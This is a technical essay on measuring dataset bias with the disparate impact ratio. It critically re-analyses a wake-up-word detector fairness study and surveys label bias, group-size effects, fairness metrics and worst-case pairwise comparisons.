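The distinction matters for the wake-up-word study by López and colleagues, published in 2026 in the proceedings of a workshop on speech and language models. They asked whether a detector for "OK Aura" works equally well for speakers of different sexes, ages and accents, and whether they could narrow any gaps without giving the model demographic information. Their Spanish-language corpus has about 5,800 clips, or 4.5 hours of audio, from 546 speakers.

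*TASE* (Cámbara, López and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail on the second of Telefónica's two rounds of recording. That round added 1,247 clips from 80 speakers to the first round's roughly 4,300 clips of the phrase. The speakers read seven types of sentences. Two types contain "OK Aura", and the other five contain only part of it or something similar, such as "Hola Laura". The two rounds yielded 4,651 clips with the phrase, so about 350 of the second-round clips, or 28%, must contain it. Outside researchers can request access to the second round, available as the *Okey Aura Wake-up Word Dataset* (2024), but it makes up less than a quarter of the corpus.

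For attributes with more than two groups, López and colleagues report only the DI of the most imbalanced pair. Their results for the training and validation clips are:

| Attribute | "Disadvantaged" group | "Advantaged" group | DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Female | Male | 0.717 |
| Age | 21–30 | 41–50 | 0.680 |
| Accent | Northern Spain | Central southern Spain | 0.169 |

The paper says it reports the "maximum ratio" across all pairs. But the formula puts the disadvantaged group in the numerator, so the most imbalanced pair has the minimum ratio. "Maximum" is right only if the ratio is inverted, which gives 1/0.169 = 5.9 for accent.

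### Do the ratios measure labels or group sizes?

By the paper's definition, the reported DI of 0.717 should mean that the phrase is 0.717 times as common in women's clips as in men's. But the paper also reports 2,131 clips from women and 2,974 from men, so the share ratio is 0.717 to three decimal places as well. The ratio of label rates could have the same value, but that would be quite a coincidence.

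The paper also describes the three figures as "representation imbalances" and says that men are overrepresented relative to women, that the 41–50 group dominates the 21–30 group, and that central southern Spain is disproportionately represented. These claims concern how many clips each group has, and a ratio of label rates could not support them.

The accent figure would also be hard to explain as a ratio of label rates. A label rate cannot exceed 1, so a DI of 0.169 would mean that at most 17% of the northern clips contain the phrase. Most of the corpus is positive, and even the second round is about 28% positive. Even if no northern speakers had taken part in the first round, their clips would have had to contain the phrase unusually rarely.

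The groups can be compared more directly on the test clips. Beside each group's test score, the paper lists a figure called "support", which in such tables normally means the number of examples of the class being scored, here clips with the phrase. If so, 70 of the 90 northern test clips (78%) and 278 of the 313 central southern ones (89%) are positive, which gives a DI of 0.88. The DI is 0.87 for sex and 0.95 for the two age groups. All three are much closer to 1 than the published figures.

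None of this proves that the published figures are share ratios. The test clips come from different speakers than the training and validation clips, and the paper doesn't report the label rates by group that would settle the question for the training and validation clips. The test data also contain some evidence against the group-size reading, because non-native speakers have fewer clips than northern speakers (49 against 90). If the training data are similar, the most unequal pair by size would be non-native and central southern speakers, which is not the pair in the paper. Still, the group-size reading seems much more likely, at least for sex.

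If 0.717 is only a share ratio and the label rates are equal, the detector has 72 clips of women saying the phrase for every 100 of men. If 0.717 is also the true DI, the identity gives 0.7165 × 0.717, or 51 clips for every 100. In the first case Telefónica should record more women, and in the second it should also change what it asks women to say.

López and colleagues also trained the detector on public recordings of Spanish speech and noise, which they could not include in the fairness analysis because the demographic information was missing or unsuitable. They don't say how many clips they added, but Cámbara and colleagues' 2022 system used 50,737 clips without the phrase, only about 900 of them from the two OK Aura rounds. If the newer training mix is similar, a DI calculated on OK Aura alone covers nearly all the positive examples and very few of the negative ones. The number of positive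 clips from each group might then be more informative than either group's label rate.

### The detector's scores by group

The detector is a small neural network that can run on a phone. López and colleagues measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of clips with the phrase that it detects):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

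An equivalent formula is 2T/(2T + E), where T is the number of correct detections and E is the number of errors, counting both missed phrases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1. We can use this formula to calculate the number of errors from each published score. For example, the 21–30 group's score of 0.9956 is 228/229, which means 114 correct detections and one error. The last column of the next table comes from this calculation, and everything else comes from the paper.

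| Group | Speakers | Test clips | Clips with the phrase | F1 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 27 | 321 | 296 | 0.9863 | 8 |
| Women | 20 | 254 | 204 | 0.9825 | 7 |
| Age 21–30 | 11 | 135 | 115 | 0.9956 | 1 |
| Age 31–40 | 11 | 138 | 118 | 0.9828 | 4 |
| Age 41–50 | 24 | 295 | 265 | 0.9827 | 9 |
| Central southern | 26 | 313 | 278 | 0.9873 | 7 |
| Southern | 7 | 84 | 84 | 0.9818 | 3 |
| Northern | 7 | 90 | 70 | 0.9781 | 3 |
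| Non-native | 4 | 49 | 39 | 0.9870 | 1 |

For sex and accent, the scores fall in the order one would expect from the data. Women score slightly lower than men, and among the four accent groups, northern speakers score lowest and central southern speakers highest. For age, the order is reversed. The 21–30 group, which the paper calls disadvantaged in the data, has the best score of any group, and the "advantaged" 41–50 group has the worst score of the three age bands.

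The size of the imbalance doesn't match the size of the performance gap either. Accent has by far the most extreme DI, but age has the largest gap in F1 between any two groups, at 0.0129, compared with 0.0092 for accent and 0.0038 for sex. López and colleagues conclude that imbalance in the data "co-occurs" with gaps in performance. This is true in that every attribute has both, but anyone who used the three DIs to predict where the detector would do worst would have picked the wrong attribute and, within age, the wrong group.

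With only three attributes, this is weak evidence against the DI as a predictor, and the gaps themselves are uncertain. The detector made 15 errors in the whole test. Nine were in the 41–50 group, which would have had about two at the 21–30 group's error rate. That difference is suggestive, but the test set has only 47 speakers, and clips from one speaker are not independent evidence. López, Luque and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Wake-up Word Detection by Two-stage Multi-resolution Ensembles*, tested a detector of the same design and calculated confidence intervals. When the speech was 15 to 20 decibels louder than the background noise, the F1 score was 0.988, with a 95% interval from 0.977 to 0.996. That interval is wider than the largest gap between age groups, and it covers all the test speakers together, so an interval for a single group would normally be wider still.

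López and colleagues ask readers to treat the fairness figures as "indicative trends", since some groups have few speakers. They considered one attribute at a time, so the study cannot show whether, for instance, older women with a regional accent fare worse than any of these groups. They note that F1 does not separate missed phrases from false alarms, which bother users in different ways. They also tested the detector at only one sensitivity setting, and the gaps might differ at another.

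The paper also leaves out every group with fewer than 20 test clips. This removes two of the five age bands, because the test set has nobody aged 20 or under and only one speaker over 50. It also removes 11 of the 15 accent labels, including all the Latin American ones. The rule seems to apply to the training data too, as the paper uses it for "bias quantification" in general. The published DIs are therefore for the most imbalanced pair among the groups with at least 20 test clips. The paper says the training data contain comparatively few clips from the youngest and oldest speakers, so a share ratio that included those speakers would probably be well below 0.68.

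### Attempts to narrow the gaps

López and colleagues then tried several ways of training the detector to treat groups more equally. The most consistent was frequency masking, which blanks out a random band of frequencies in a fifth of the training clips. This is meant to stop the model from relying on cues, such as pitch, that vary with sex, age and accent. They report that masking reduced the gap in F1 by 39.94% for sex, 83.65% for age and 40.48% for accent.

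The paper defines the gap as the largest difference between any two groups. The reduction it reports for sex matches this definition, but those for age and accent do not. The paper's largest gaps after masking are 0.0052 for age and 0.0089 for accent, which are reductions of 60% and 3%.

The higher figures seem to come from comparing only the pair named in the DI table. For accent, the difference between central southern and northern speakers fell from 0.0092 to 0.0054, a reduction of about 40%. But non-native speakers had the highest score after masking, so the largest gap was now between them and northern speakers, and it had hardly changed. For age, comparing only the 21–30 and 41–50 groups gives exactly 83.65% if the younger group had three errors and therefore a score of 0.9868. The paper reports 0.9880, but no whole number of errors on 115 positive clips gives that score, so it is probably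 a misprint.

The accent gap also narrowed with masking, but only because the score fell for central southern speakers, the largest accent group. Their score dropped from 0.9873 to 0.9835, which corresponds to nine errors instead of seven. The scores of northern, southern and non-native speakers did not change.

Two other methods appear to have widened the accent gap by 20.13%. One simulated the sound of different microphones, and the other, knowledge distillation, trained the small detector to imitate a much larger model. López and colleagues suggest that distillation did not help with accents because the recordings contain too few accents. But the gap would widen by exactly 20.13% if the detector made one fewer error on central southern speakers and the results for northern speakers stayed the same.

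## What unequal labels say about the trained model

People who calculate the DI of a dataset usually expect a model trained on it to treat the groups unequally. That expectation depends on four assumptions:

- The difference in label rates is a fault in the data.
- A model trained on the data will learn the difference.
- The model will make predictions about people like those in the data.
- Equal positive rates are the kind of fairness that matters for the application.

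If one of them fails, a model trained on data with a low DI can still work equally well for everyone. The OK Aura detector did best on the age group that its developers had called disadvantaged. A dataset with a DI of 1 can also produce an unfair model.

### Faults in the data and real differences

Two groups' label rates can differ because the outcome really is more common in one group, because of how someone collected the examples, or because the labels are wrong more often for one group. The last of these is label bias. In symbols, a group's label rate is

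label rate = b × s + (1 − b) × e

where b is the base rate (the true frequency of the outcome), s is the share of true positives that received a positive label, and e is the share of true negatives that received one by mistake. The dataset contains only the left-hand side, and many combinations of b, s and e give the same result.

Biased labels can have a DI of exactly 1. Suppose 15% of one group and 30% of another have diabetes, and doctors diagnose 80% of the cases in the first group and 40% in the second, with no false diagnoses. The label rate is 12% in both groups. But for every 1,000 people in each group, doctors have missed 30 cases in the first and 180 in the second, and a model that reproduced their labels perfectly would miss the same people.

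The dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is partly about whether the data reflect a difference in reoffending or a difference in how often reoffences are recorded. The news organisation ProPublica published a dataset of defendants with their scores and later records. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which 61% of white defendants and 48% of Black defendants have the favourable label, which means no recorded reoffence within two years. The DI is 0.78. These rates would arise if the records were complete and 39% of white defendants and 52% of Black defendants reoffended. They would also arise if 60% of both groups reoffended and the police caught 65% of the white reoffenders and 87% of the Black ones.

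Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that rearrest data magnify racial disparities instead of reflecting actual risk. They point out that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. They also quote an opposing view from Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who argue that Black defendants have higher risk scores partly because they are more likely to have prior arrests, which predict reoffending. But earlier arrests will also predict later ones if the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

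Ceccon and colleagues propose a way to detect label bias without outside data. They train a model on the labels and check whether it separates positives from negatives less well in the disadvantaged group. When they corrupted labels at random, this measure rose on nearly every dataset, although the rise on COMPAS was barely noticeable. Random corruption makes labels harder to predict, but real bias doesn't always do so. If an employer always demands a higher test score from one group, the labels follow a consistent rule that a model can learn. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

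Differences that come from the collection process are easier to recognise, since the developers usually know how they collected the data. Suppose a team building a skin cancer detector gathers every photograph of a cancer it can find, 400 on light skin and 100 on dark skin, and then adds photographs of healthy skin from its own staff, 1,600 light and 100 dark. The label rates are 20% and 50%, so the DI is 0.4. The labels are all correct, but the rates don't measure how common skin cancer is in either group. The difference could still do harm, because a model trained on these photographs may learn to treat dark skin as a sign of cancer.

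A gap can also reverse when one takes another variable into account. In this invented example, a university admits students to two programmes:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less competitive programme | 480 of 800 (60%) | 130 of 200 (65%) | 1.08 |
| More competitive programme | 40 of 200 (20%) | 200 of 800 (25%) | 1.25 |
| Both | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) | 0.63 |

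Women have a higher acceptance rate than men in each programme but a much lower rate overall, because most of them applied to the programme that rejects most applicants. This is Simpson's paradox. *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online teaching text, illustrates it with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where women's overall acceptance rate was lower because they often applied to competitive programmes.

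A gap can remain even among applicants with the same test score. The same text describes a hiring model, trained on synthetic data, that selects 35% of women and 56% of men with the top score, so test scores do not explain the gap. Even when a variable does explain a gap, the gap may still be unfair. If schools had steered girls away from the subjects required by the less competitive programme, the ratio of 0.63 would describe the unfairness better than the ratios above 1.

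### Features that reveal the group

If the features had the same distribution in both groups, a model that used only these features would give positive predictions at the same rate in both, no matter how unequal the labels were. The model can learn to predict different rates only if the features contain some information about group membership.

Models trained on unequal labels often make unequal predictions. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, trained models on the Adult dataset, a set of 1994 US census records where the positive label is an income above $50,000. Removing gender from the features left the disparate impact ratio of the predictions almost unchanged, presumably because other features, such as occupation and working hours, carried much of the same information.

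The theorem behind Feldman and colleagues' certificate in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* gives an exact link between a classifier's DI and how well someone could guess the group. It uses the balanced error rate, which is the average of the two groups' error rates when one guesses people's group from their features. Guessing at random gives 1/2. The theorem states that a dataset allows a DI of 0.8 or less if and only if someone can guess the group with a balanced error rate of at most

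1/2 − β/8

where β is the share of the disadvantaged group that the classifier selects.

The proof uses a classifier's decisions to guess each person's group, treating everyone it selects as advantaged and everyone it rejects as disadvantaged. If the classifier selects a share β of the disadvantaged group and a share π of the advantaged group, the guess is wrong for β of the disadvantaged group and 1 − π of the advantaged group, so the balanced error rate is (1 + β − π)/2. If the DI is at most 0.8, then π is at least 1.25β, so the balanced error rate is at most 1/2 − β/8. The converse also holds, since anyone who can guess the group that well can select exactly the people they guess to be advantaged, which gives a DI of at most 0.8. For the screening firm, β is 0.67 and π is 0.90, so the balanced error rate is 0.385. This is below the threshold of 0.416, as expected for a DI of 0.74.

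To certify a dataset, Feldman and colleagues use its recorded outcomes to estimate β, the share of the disadvantaged group that is selected, and check whether the lowest achievable balanced error rate in predicting group membership is above the threshold. Passing this check rules out disparate impact only from classifiers that select at least that share of the disadvantaged group. A classifier that selects 1% of the advantaged group and nobody else has a DI of 0, yet using its output to predict group membership gives a balanced error rate of 0.495, barely better than chance. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves more generally that a balanced error rate of 1/2 does not rule out disparate impact at any level.

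The theorem is about what some classifier could do with the features. Ceccon and colleagues tested what ordinary models do when they train on unequal labels. In five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets, they relabelled a share f of the disadvantaged group's positive training examples as negative and left the test labels unchanged. This multiplies the DI by 1 − f, so relabelling all those positive examples brings the DI to 0 in every dataset. They then measured the gap between the groups' true positive rates, where each rate is the share of people with a positive test label whom the model predicts to be positive.

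The next table orders their results by how well the features predict the group. The score in the second column is the probability that a model trained to recognise the group ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The DIs come from the label rates in the paper.

| Dataset and attribute | How well features reveal the group | DI of original labels | Gap, original labels | Gap, training DI of 0 |
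|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Crime rates of communities, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
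| Census employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The gaps in the last column range from 0.09 to 0.67, although all eight training sets have the same DI. The gap is largest where the features reveal the group almost perfectly. It hardly changes on COMPAS and the census employment data, where the features reveal the group poorly. Bad labels can still do damage there, because a model that cannot distinguish the groups can't confine the false negatives to one of them. The advantaged group's true positive rate also fell on these two datasets and on German credit.

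Reducing the number of disadvantaged people in the training data had much less effect. Even when Ceccon and colleagues removed the whole group, the gap increased significantly only for gender in the X-rays (from 0.01 to 0.06) and gender in Adult (from 0.08 to 0.21). In six of the eight cases, the gap was slightly smaller when they left the group out than when they included it with a fifth of its positive labels wrong. Most of those differences are within the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that leaving the group out helps, though better evidence that adding people with wrong labels doesn't reduce the gap.

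### From label rates to predicted rates

Even when a model learns the difference between groups, the DI of its predictions can be far from the DI of its training labels. A crude model might use only each applicant's group and predict the more likely label for that group. In the screening firm's records, most applicants in both groups received an invitation (90% and 67%), so this model would predict an invitation for everyone, and the DI would rise from 0.74 to 1. If the rates had been 60% for white applicants and 40% for Black applicants, it would predict an invitation for every white applicant and no Black applicant, and the DI would fall from 0.67 to 0. The two datasets have similar DIs but lead to opposite results because the model predicts an invitation only when the probability of one is above one half.

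Real models have more features, but they use cut-offs too. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which studies automated scoring of the work of English language learners, defines bias amplification as the gap between groups in the predictions minus the gap in the labels. One can trace it to errors, because for any group

predicted rate = label rate + false positives − false negatives

with both kinds of error as shares of the group. A group's predicted rate falls below its label rate when the model misses more positives than it invents.

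Besse and colleagues calculated the DI of the labels in the Adult data as 0.36 for gender (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.38) and 0.60 for ethnic origin (0.57 to 0.64). They then trained a logistic regression, a decision tree, a gradient boosting model (which combines many small decision trees) and a neural network. The predictions of all four models had a lower DI than the labels for gender, and all but the decision tree's did for ethnic origin. Only about 24% of people in the data had high incomes, and the models missed high earners more often than they wrongly predicted a high income, especially among women. Training on equal numbers of men and women gave similar results.

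They also compared COMPAS scores with recorded reoffending. The DI between non-white and white defendants was 0.76 in the records and 0.71 in the scores, but the confidence intervals overlap (0.72 to 0.81 and 0.68 to 0.74). Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use causal methods, which try to isolate the effect of race itself, and also find that models such as COMPAS worsen the racial bias in the data. Narla's lending models also exaggerated the real difference in defaults between low-income and high-income borrowers. With the usual cut-off, a model flags only borrowers whose estimated risk of default is above one half. Few borrowers are that risky, and people with low incomes probably make up a larger share of them than of defaulters generally.

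Models don't always amplify the imbalance in their labels. Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024), in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, calculated the DI of both labels and predictions for eight combinations of dataset and attribute. They trained four types of model 50 times each on every combination, for a total of 1,600 runs. Models built from decision trees were sometimes fairer than the labels they learned from.

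They also claim that a model cannot be biased against a group if its training data are unbiased, which is wrong if "unbiased" means equal label rates. Suppose 40% of past students in each of two groups earned a degree. A college has school reports that show exactly who will graduate in one group, but it has no useful information about the other. A model that predicts the more likely label will predict a degree for 40% of the first group and for nobody in the second, because each person in the second group has a 40% chance of graduating. The DI is 1 in the labels and 0 in the predictions.

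Shome and colleagues repeatedly trained models on random 60% samples of the training data, so the label rates varied between samples. The DI of the labels and the DI of the predictions mostly rose and fell together. When they used all the training data, the correlation largely disappeared, as one would expect, since the label rates barely varied. The study is evidence that a change in the labels of a given dataset tends to carry over to the model's predictions. It doesn't show that a dataset with a DI of 0.5 will produce a less fair model than a different dataset with a DI of 0.7.

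### Experiments with facial expressions

*Biased Heritage* compares unequal labels with unequal group sizes more directly, because Dominguez-Catena and colleagues created both kinds of imbalance themselves. They began with AffectNet, the collection of labelled faces, and drew a subset in which every demographic group had the same number of photographs for each emotion. From this they built biased training sets in three ways:

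- They changed one group's share of the photographs by the same amount for every emotion, which made group sizes unequal but kept label rates equal.
- They changed its share of the happy faces only.
- They raised its share of the angry faces and lowered its share of the sad faces, or the reverse.

Each method had 11 settings, from excluding the target group to including only that group. The target group was women in the gender experiments and white people in the race experiments. There were 66 designs, each repeated three times with random variation, giving 198 pairs of a dataset and a model. All the gender datasets had the same number of photographs and the same mix of emotions, as did all the race datasets. The researchers used ResNet50, a standard image classification network, for every model and tested the models on AffectNet's own test photographs.

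Across the whole set, Cramér's V, which measures the association between group and emotion in the training data, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the demographic parity gap in the predictions and above 0.53 with each of the six other measures of model bias. Measures of unequal group sizes had almost no correlation with any of these seven measures (below 0.15 in absolute value).

To calculate the gap, the researchers take the largest difference between any two groups in how often the model predicts each emotion, then average over the emotions. Their formula gives every true emotion equal weight within each group, so a perfect model would have a gap of 0 even if one group smiled more in the test photographs. Ordinary demographic parity would give that model a nonzero gap. The correlation of 0.70 therefore shows that unequal labels in training led to unequal mistakes.

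Group sizes did matter in the experiments that changed nothing else. Their correlation with one measure of model bias, which compares each group's true positive rates with those of the best-recognised group, reached 0.83. It was still above 0.68 without the extreme datasets, in which a group had disappeared. So the low correlations in the full set partly reflect the stronger effect of unequal labels in the other experiments.

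These rank correlations show whether two quantities rise together but not how much one changes the other, so they can conceal differences in the size of an effect. In the experiments on race, removing all white people from the happy faces hardly changed the demographic parity gap, while making all the happy faces white roughly doubled it. The DI of the most imbalanced pair for the label "happy" is 0 in both cases. Biasing two emotions at once also generally affected the models more than biasing one, although the datasets with two biased emotions were less biased as measured by Cramér's V.

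Because the researchers changed the data deliberately, their experiments are much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of existing datasets. But the experiments cover only one task and one type of network, many of the imbalances are more extreme than a developer is likely to encounter, and another model estimated each person's gender and race. Ceccon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about labels and group sizes using different data, which makes the conclusion more credible. In both studies, however, the labels were clearly wrong or skewed by design. A DI that reflects a real difference between groups may affect a model differently.

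### Who the model is used on

A selection rate depends on the applicants as well as on the model. Suppose the screening firm's software learned to invite every applicant with a degree and no one else. If 90% of its white applicants and 67% of its Black applicants have degrees, the DI of the invitations is 0.74. If the firm opens an office in a city where 70% of both groups have degrees, the same software has a DI of 1 there. Conversely, a model trained on carefully balanced data can produce unequal selection rates when its developer sells it to employers whose applicants differ from the people in that data.

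Some datasets leave out people on whom the trained model will be used. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, so the default rates in Narla's data describe only people the lender had accepted. Among them, low-income borrowers defaulted 1.44 times as often as high-income ones. A model that screens new applicants will also be used on people the lender would have refused, and nobody knows how often they would have defaulted. If the lender had been stricter with low-income applicants, those it accepted would be unusually safe, and the ratio among all applicants would be higher than 1.44.

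Ceccon and colleagues warn that label bias is likely to go unnoticed when the test data come from the same source as the training data. In the diabetes example, a model that copied the doctors' diagnoses would get a perfect score in both groups. Ceccon and colleagues therefore recommend prioritising testing over training when carefully labelled examples from disadvantaged groups are scarce. This fits their finding that adding such examples to the training data usually made little difference.

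### Equal positive rates and equal error rates

*Group Fairness Metrics* notes that a model that makes no mistakes cannot satisfy demographic parity (equal positive rates) if the base rates differ. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B would repay a loan. A perfect model approves exactly those people, so its DI is 0.4. To approve both groups at 35%, a lender would have to refuse 150 people in group A who would have repaid and approve 150 in group B who would default. Any other common rate between 20% and 50% also requires at least 300 mistakes.

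The main alternatives compare error rates. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in every group. Equalized odds also requires the same false positive rate, which is the share of true negatives that the model wrongly predicts to be positive. If the two rates are t and f in both groups, a group with base rate b has a selection rate of

f + b × (t − f)

When base rates differ, the selection rates can only be equal if t = f, which means that the model is no more likely to select a person who would repay than one who would not. A useful model therefore cannot satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity. For t = 0.98 and f = 0.02, the results are:

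| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| True positive rate | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| False positive rate | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The DI is 0.42 even though the error rates are identical. Precision also differs, because group B has fewer true positives and more chances for false positives. An approved applicant in group B is four times as likely to default as one in group A (8% against 2%). A lender that judged fairness by how reliable its approvals are might therefore call this model unfair to group A, while one that judged it by error rates would call it fair.

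In the last row, F1 falls from 0.98 to 0.95 only because positives are rarer in group B, which matters for studies such as López and colleagues' that compare groups by F1. The effect is much smaller when most examples are positive. With the error rates in the table, the difference in label rates between northern and central southern speakers in the OK Aura test (78% and 89%) would lower the northern F1 by only about 0.002, while the actual difference in F1 was 0.009. Comparing true and false positive rates instead would remove the problem, but these rates are unreliable when calculated from few examples. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* found that comparisons of true or false positive rates became unstable when one label was very rare, and comparisons of precision even more so.

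Changing a model to equalise positive rates can also have undesirable results. Besse and colleagues set a separate cut-off for women in the Adult data to raise the DI to about 0.8. Overall accuracy fell only moderately, but the model wrongly predicted high incomes for many more women. A lender using such predictions could give women loans they can't repay.

Narla's 2026 study examines this kind of adjustment in eight evaluations, using seven data sources from fields including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. It uses a Fairlearn tool that sets a different cut-off for each group without changing the trained model. With demographic parity as the target, the tool narrowed the gap in positive rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it was originally above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was originally below 0.05. Four of the five failures among the large gaps disappear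 when groups with fewer than 30 test records are left out, and the fifth disappears when the cut-offs are set on data that was not used to train the model.

The lending results are the clearest warning about the ratio, because the tool brought it close to 1 by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level. That is twice the share who defaulted, so at least half of those it flagged would have repaid. Narla notes that the demand for parity is only part of the cause. The original model used the standard cut-off of one half, while the tool chose cut-offs that maximise the average of the true positive and true negative rates. This favours flagging anyone whose risk is above average, which would have raised the number of predicted defaults even without a fairness requirement. The study did not test the new cut-off rule on its own, so it cannot separate the two effects.

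The loss of accuracy from equalizing rates also varied between models. In the law school data, three models reduced the difference in predicted pass rates for the bar exam by 96% to 97%. Two of them lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy, and the third lost one.

Whether demographic parity is the right aim depends partly on how much one trusts the labels. Ceccon and colleagues consider it most relevant where a positive outcome is desirable and reliable labels are hard to obtain, as in hiring, credit and criminal justice. They favour equal opportunity where the labels are reasonably accurate and missing a positive case is especially harmful, as in medicine. Error rates are only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them. A model that copied the biased diabetes diagnoses would satisfy demographic parity and, measured against those diagnoses, equalized odds, but it would miss six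 times as many cases in one group as in the other.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use the same reasoning to question whether fairness makes models less accurate. If rearrest records exaggerate the risk that Black defendants pose, some of the "errors" that a fairness constraint adds are corrections, and a model can become less accurate on the recorded labels while becoming better at predicting actual crime. Whether this happens depends on the size and direction of the label bias. Equalising the positive rates would overcorrect if only part of the recorded difference were false.

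### Following up a low ratio

Despite these problems, the DI is a reasonable way to choose which datasets to examine first. Ranking the eight rows of Ceccon and colleagues' results by the DI of the original labels gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the gap in true positive rates, with a rank correlation of 0.90. There are two exceptions: gender in the Adult data has a DI of 0.36 but a gap of only 0.08, while race in COMPAS has a DI of 0.78 and a gap of 0.17. The evidence is limited because there are only eight results, two of them from the same dataset, and the test labels contain any bias that was in the original labels.

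In *Detecting Risk of Biased Output with Balance Measures*, Mecati, Vetrò and Torchiano (2022) found that four measures of how evenly a training set is divided among groups could detect a risk of unfair output, although the level that indicated risk depended heavily on the measure. In related work on six large datasets, Vetrò, Torchiano and Mecati obtained the best results with the imbalance ratio, which is the smallest group's share divided by the largest group's. These findings are compatible with the experiments in which removing people from the training data did little harm, because a small group may also have worse labels or less informative features. Its size could then be a useful warning without being the cause.

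The DI also takes little computation to recalculate when new data arrive. Shome and colleagues suggest using it before retraining a model to detect changes that might affect the system's fairness. Comparing values over time avoids some of the difficulties of interpreting a single value. If a lender's DI has been 0.85 for years and falls to 0.65 in a month, something has changed, whether in the applicants, the lending policy or the way staff record decisions.

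After finding a low ratio, a developer can compare people with similar qualifications and train a simple model to see how well the features predict the group. Finding a second label for the same outcome may be the most informative step. Ceccon and colleagues advise practitioners to consider several possible labels before choosing one. In the diabetes example, blood tests on a random sample from each group would show rates of about 15% and 30%, which gives a DI of 0.5, while the diagnoses have a DI of 1. Comparing the two labels would reveal the missed cases, which can't be detected from the diagnoses or from a model trained on them.

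## What the most imbalanced pair shows and hides

An attribute with K groups gives K(K−1)/2 ratios, one for each pair. Sex recorded only as women and men gives one ratio, five age bands give 10, and the 15 accent labels in OK Aura give 105. Few readers would work through 105 ratios, so people usually report the most extreme one. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) describes measuring the largest disparity as "the common approach in the fairness literature", and Fairlearn's demographic parity ratio also reports only the most extreme ratio.

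The maximum pairwise ratio is

R = highest label rate / lowest label rate

and its reciprocal, 1/R, is the DI of the most imbalanced pair. There is no need to calculate all 105 ratios to find it. In any other pair, the higher rate is at most the highest of all and the lower rate is at least the lowest of all, so their ratio cannot exceed R. For 15 accents, it is enough to calculate 15 rates and divide once. The other 13 rates could lie anywhere between the two extremes without changing the result, and most of the measure's strengths and weaknesses follow from that.

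### Reasons to report it

The main reason to report the most imbalanced pair is that its DI is a lower bound for every other pair. If the most imbalanced pair has a DI of 0.85, every pair has a DI of at least 0.85. An average of the ratios gives no such guarantee, since a hundred high ratios could mask one very low one.

R also doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, so a large group cannot hide a

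 small group's low rate. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a majority whose rate is 0.8 and a minority whose rate is 0.1. R is 8 whether the minority makes up half the population or 1% of it. The paper contrasts this with a measure by Michael Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies each group's distance from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. For a minority with share p, that product is 0.7 × p × (1 − p). It falls from 0.175 to 0.007 as the minority shrinks from 50% to 1% of the population, even though the minority's rate is still 0.1.

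Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, object that this weighting lowers the standard for small groups, which often include the people who most need protection. If the tolerance is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, because its weighted gap cannot reach 0.01. The weighting also rewards developers for collecting less data. Suppose a model is right about 85% of people overall but only 15% of one group. The weighted gap is 0.007 if that group is 1% of the data and 0.14 if it is 20% (the paper prints 0.014), so the model looks fairer when the group makes up less of the data.

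Kearns and colleagues weight by group size because nobody can estimate a tiny group's rate precisely, and Foulds and colleagues concede that a utilitarian might want to help large groups first. But someone who sees only the product of a small group's low rate and its size can't recover either one.

With R, the analyst also doesn't have to choose a reference group, because the data determine which two groups to compare. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) points out that researchers often compare everyone with the most privileged group, which can reinforce the idea that this group is the norm. If researchers instead compare each group with the whole population, small groups will usually be the ones that seem to deviate, because the largest group has the most influence on the overall rate. Wang and colleagues would still rather have researchers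 choose pairs from knowledge of the context, as social scientists do when they compare working-class women with working-class men.

### Differential fairness and worst-case comparisons

Foulds and colleagues turned the maximum pairwise ratio into a formal definition, differential fairness. A dataset or model is ε-differentially fair if

e^−ε ≤ P(Y=y | G=i) / P(Y=y | G=j) ≤ e^ε

for every pair of groups i and j and every label y. An ε of 0 means equal rates, and the four-fifths threshold corresponds to −ln 0.8 = 0.223. The smallest ε that satisfies the condition is the natural logarithm of R, calculated for whichever label gives the larger value.

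The definition covers both labels, so nobody has to decide which one counts as positive. For the screening firm, the larger R is for rejections, 0.33/0.10 = 3.3, so ε is ln 3.3 = 1.19.

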